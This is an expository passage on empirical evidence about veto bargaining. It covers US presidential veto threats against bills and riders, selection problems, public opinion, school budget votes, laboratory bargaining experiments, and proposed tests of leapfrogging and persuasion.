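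No president in the table's sample signed a threatened bill that Congress had left unchanged, so nobody seems ever to have called a bluff. This pattern is suspicious because the readers relied partly on the messages presidents issue when they sign or veto a bill. A president who signs after a threat has good reason to say that he won something, so some failed bluffs may have been counted as concessions.

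### Threats against single provisions

Later work compares parts of bills instead of whole bills, which gives many more observations and a natural comparison group. Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, followed hundreds of riders from 1985 to 2008. A rider is a provision on another subject that Congress attaches to a spending bill to make it hard for the president to refuse. Their summary for a general audience, LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016), reports that before final passage Congress removed 58 per cent of the riders that drew a veto threat and 18 per cent of those that did not.

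Much of this happened in the Senate, where a threat made a filibuster more likely and also made senators more likely to strip the rider out themselves. In Matthews's model, a threat works because a single proposer learns from it what the president will accept. These results suggest that a threat also strengthens the rider's opponents in Congress, who can cite it as a reason to hold up the bill.

The difference between 18 and 58 per cent may not be the effect of the threat, because presidents choose which riders to threaten. The comparison exaggerates the effect if they pick riders that are already in trouble, and understates it if they pick those that Congress is most determined to keep. Hassell and Kernell reduced this problem by using a similar set of unthreatened riders, but researchers cannot assign threats at random.

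### Bills that never reach the president

The influence of vetoes and threats is hardest to observe when they work best, because Congress may write a bill so that no threat is needed or drop the bill altogether. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* notes that threats may deter Congress from passing legislation. Cameron and colleagues studied only bills that passed, partly because they saw no sound way to sample the others.

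Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, collected national polls from 1947 onwards that asked whether the president should carry out a threat to veto a particular bill. They could trace what happened to 20 of the bills. Presidents vetoed ten, seven died in Congress and three became law. A researcher who looked only at bills that reached the president would conclude that ten of the 13 threats ended in a veto, when the correct figure is ten of 20. Pollsters asked about prominent bills, so the share that die in Congress may be different for ordinary ones.

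The selection problem is worse for the veto power itself than for threats. Every American president has had the power, so there are no presidents without it for comparison. Cameron suggested comparing American states, whose veto rules differ, but few researchers had done so when he wrote.

### Approval ratings and blame

In the blame model, Congress provokes a veto to make voters think the president is extreme, so the president's popularity should fall. Groseclose and McCarty tested this with approval ratings from 1956 to 1992. Approval fell by about 2 percentage points after major vetoes under divided government, while minor vetoes and vetoes under unified government had no such effect.

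The result fits the model, but it also fits other explanations, such as that people may dislike seeing a president block a popular bill, whatever they infer about his views. The polls that Rice and Kernell collected help a little to separate these explanations. Across 36 questions, an average of 39 per cent of people supported the threatened veto and 48 per cent opposed it. In the polls that recorded party, support averaged 54 per cent among the president's party, 43 per cent among independents and 29 per cent among the other party. Most of the opposition comes from people who would probably not have voted for the president anyway, which limits what Congress can gain from provoking a veto.

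Opinion also depended heavily on the bill, so a Congress that wants to embarrass the president has to choose its subject carefully. Only 10 per cent supported President Clinton's threat against a 1999 bill to extend prescription drug coverage, but at least half supported him on nine other questions.

According to Cameron and McCarty, John Gilmour found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes. He took this as evidence for the blame model, since a president whose preferences are hidden should surprise Congress. That inference seems too quick, because in Matthews's model a threat precedes every veto, and a careful reporter could often predict a veto while Congress was still unsure. Among the threatened bills that presidents vetoed, Cameron and colleagues found only six that clearly fitted the profile of a blame veto, with an election close and no real prospect of an override.

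### School budgets

The high passage rate of New York's school budgets doesn't show that boards ask for less than voters would accept, even if boards are unsure of their voters' preferences. Suppose that a board wants as much spending as possible, with linear loss, and thinks that the deciding voter's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between a lowest and a highest value, both between 0 and 1/2. If the board's uncertainty is small enough that the highest value is no more than twice the lowest, its best proposal is twice the lowest, which always passes.

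Comparing first and second votes is no more informative. In the two-round version of the uniform example, the second offer fails slightly less often than the first, whereas New York's revised budgets fail far more often than its first budgets. This doesn't refute the model, because second votes take place in districts where the board misjudged its voters or the voters wanted very little.

If a board controls the agenda, each dollar taken off the fall-back budget should add a dollar to the actual budget until the board has all it wants. Researchers can test this by comparing spending in districts with different fall-backs, but not by looking at passage rates, which is why Romer and Rosenthal pointed to the Oregon tax bases of 1916.

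When the fall-back level of federal spending is low, a president who wants to spend less than Congress can credibly veto a large budget, but one who wants to spend more cannot credibly veto a small one, because a veto would leave him with even less. Cameron and McCarty report that Kiewiet and McCubbins found this pattern in appropriations, where the veto gave presidents much more power to cut spending than to increase it.

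### Bargaining in the laboratory

Economists have run the ultimatum game many times. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Proposers typically offer more than the theory predicts, and responders often reject small offers that the theory predicts they will accept.

If people behave this way in veto bargaining, the vetoer will refuse a proposal that leaves her with no gain, even though in theory she would accept it. A proposer who knows her ideal point but not how much gain she insists on then still faces hidden preferences. Vetoes could therefore occur for reasons unrelated to policy.

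Cameron and McCarty pointed out that the ultimatum game is only a partial guide to veto bargaining. In the ultimatum game, the responder is never happy with the proposer's favourite outcome, and an agreement is always possible. In 2004 they knew of little or no experimental work on veto games, especially those with repeated offers, reputation or an audience.

Nunnari (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, tested a related game in the laboratory. Three players, one of whom has a veto, divide a fixed sum in every round. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player vote for it. If it fails, the previous division stays in force. Everyone wants as much money as possible and everyone knows this, so no player has private preferences.

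In theory the veto player gradually takes almost everything. The other players can slow this down by demanding compensation for agreeing to a division that weakens them later, and the more patient they are, the more they demand. The participants behaved much as predicted. The veto player's share grew over time, but more slowly in groups with more patient players. Most proposals gave money only to the veto player and one partner.

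This is evidence about what happens when each agreement becomes the next status quo, which would disrupt leapfrogging. It doesn't bear on why vetoes occur, because a veto here never reveals a hidden preference. The veto player can also make proposals, unlike the vetoer in most of the models above. The four earlier veto-player experiments that Nunnari lists all involved a single allocation.

In the uniform example, the proposer should offer 0.667 if the vetoer can't speak, and either 0.586 or 1 if she can. An experiment on threats should compare these offers rather than the payoffs, because the proposer's expected gain differs by only 0.014 between the two games. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 10,000 rounds of each game.

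### Tests of leapfrogging and persuasion

None of the researchers above looked for leapfrogging, and nearly all of them published before Ali and colleagues described it in 2023. It would appear in the records as a vetoer rejecting a small change and then being offered a larger one. Cameron's method could detect this, because the line between yeas and nays would move away from the president on the second vote. He found that the line usually moves towards the president, which favours skimming as the normal pattern.

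The finding doesn't rule out leapfrogging. In the equilibrium Ali and colleagues describe, the second offer is higher than the first, and every later offer is lower than the one before it. A count of concessions would therefore look much the same with or without leapfrogging. And if the president signs the modest opening bill, there is no second version to compare with it.

The most useful records would contain every version of a bill, in order, with the president's objections to each. Samuel Kernell has been assembling something close to this since 2004. UC San Diego's *Veto Rhetoric* describes how he and his colleagues code each version of the bills that presidents threatened to veto in official statements. These statements also propose changes that would make the bill acceptable, and one could search them for a president who objected that a bill did too little. However, the versions inside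 Congress aren't offers, because the president can sign only the final one.

A tougher bill after a veto could also be an attempt to embarrass the president. In that case Congress expects another veto, whereas a leapfrogging proposer expects her to sign the bill.

A laboratory test would be cleaner, but the choice of parameters matters. In the earlier example, v is 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 otherwise. Leapfrogging gives the proposer 0.84δ, while an offer that both types accept at once gives him 0.8, so leapfrogging is worthwhile only if the discount factor δ is above about 0.95. If the experimenter imitated impatience by ending the game at random after a veto, the chance of ending would have to be below about 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, a participant who understood the game perfectly would not leapfrog.

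These studies also do not measure what a proposer gains by controlling the vetoer's information. An experiment could again use the uniform example, offering every vetoer 2/3 but telling some their exact ideal point and others only whether it is above −1/3. The second group should accept twice as often as the first, although the policy and the distribution of preferences are the same.

Testing persuasion outside the laboratory would require knowing which studies lobbyists commissioned, including those with unwelcome results, and what legislators believed beforehand. Voting records alone are not enough, because a lobbyist who gets a bad result may drop the proposal before a vote. A public register of commissioned studies, matched with the bills that followed, would at least show how often that happens.
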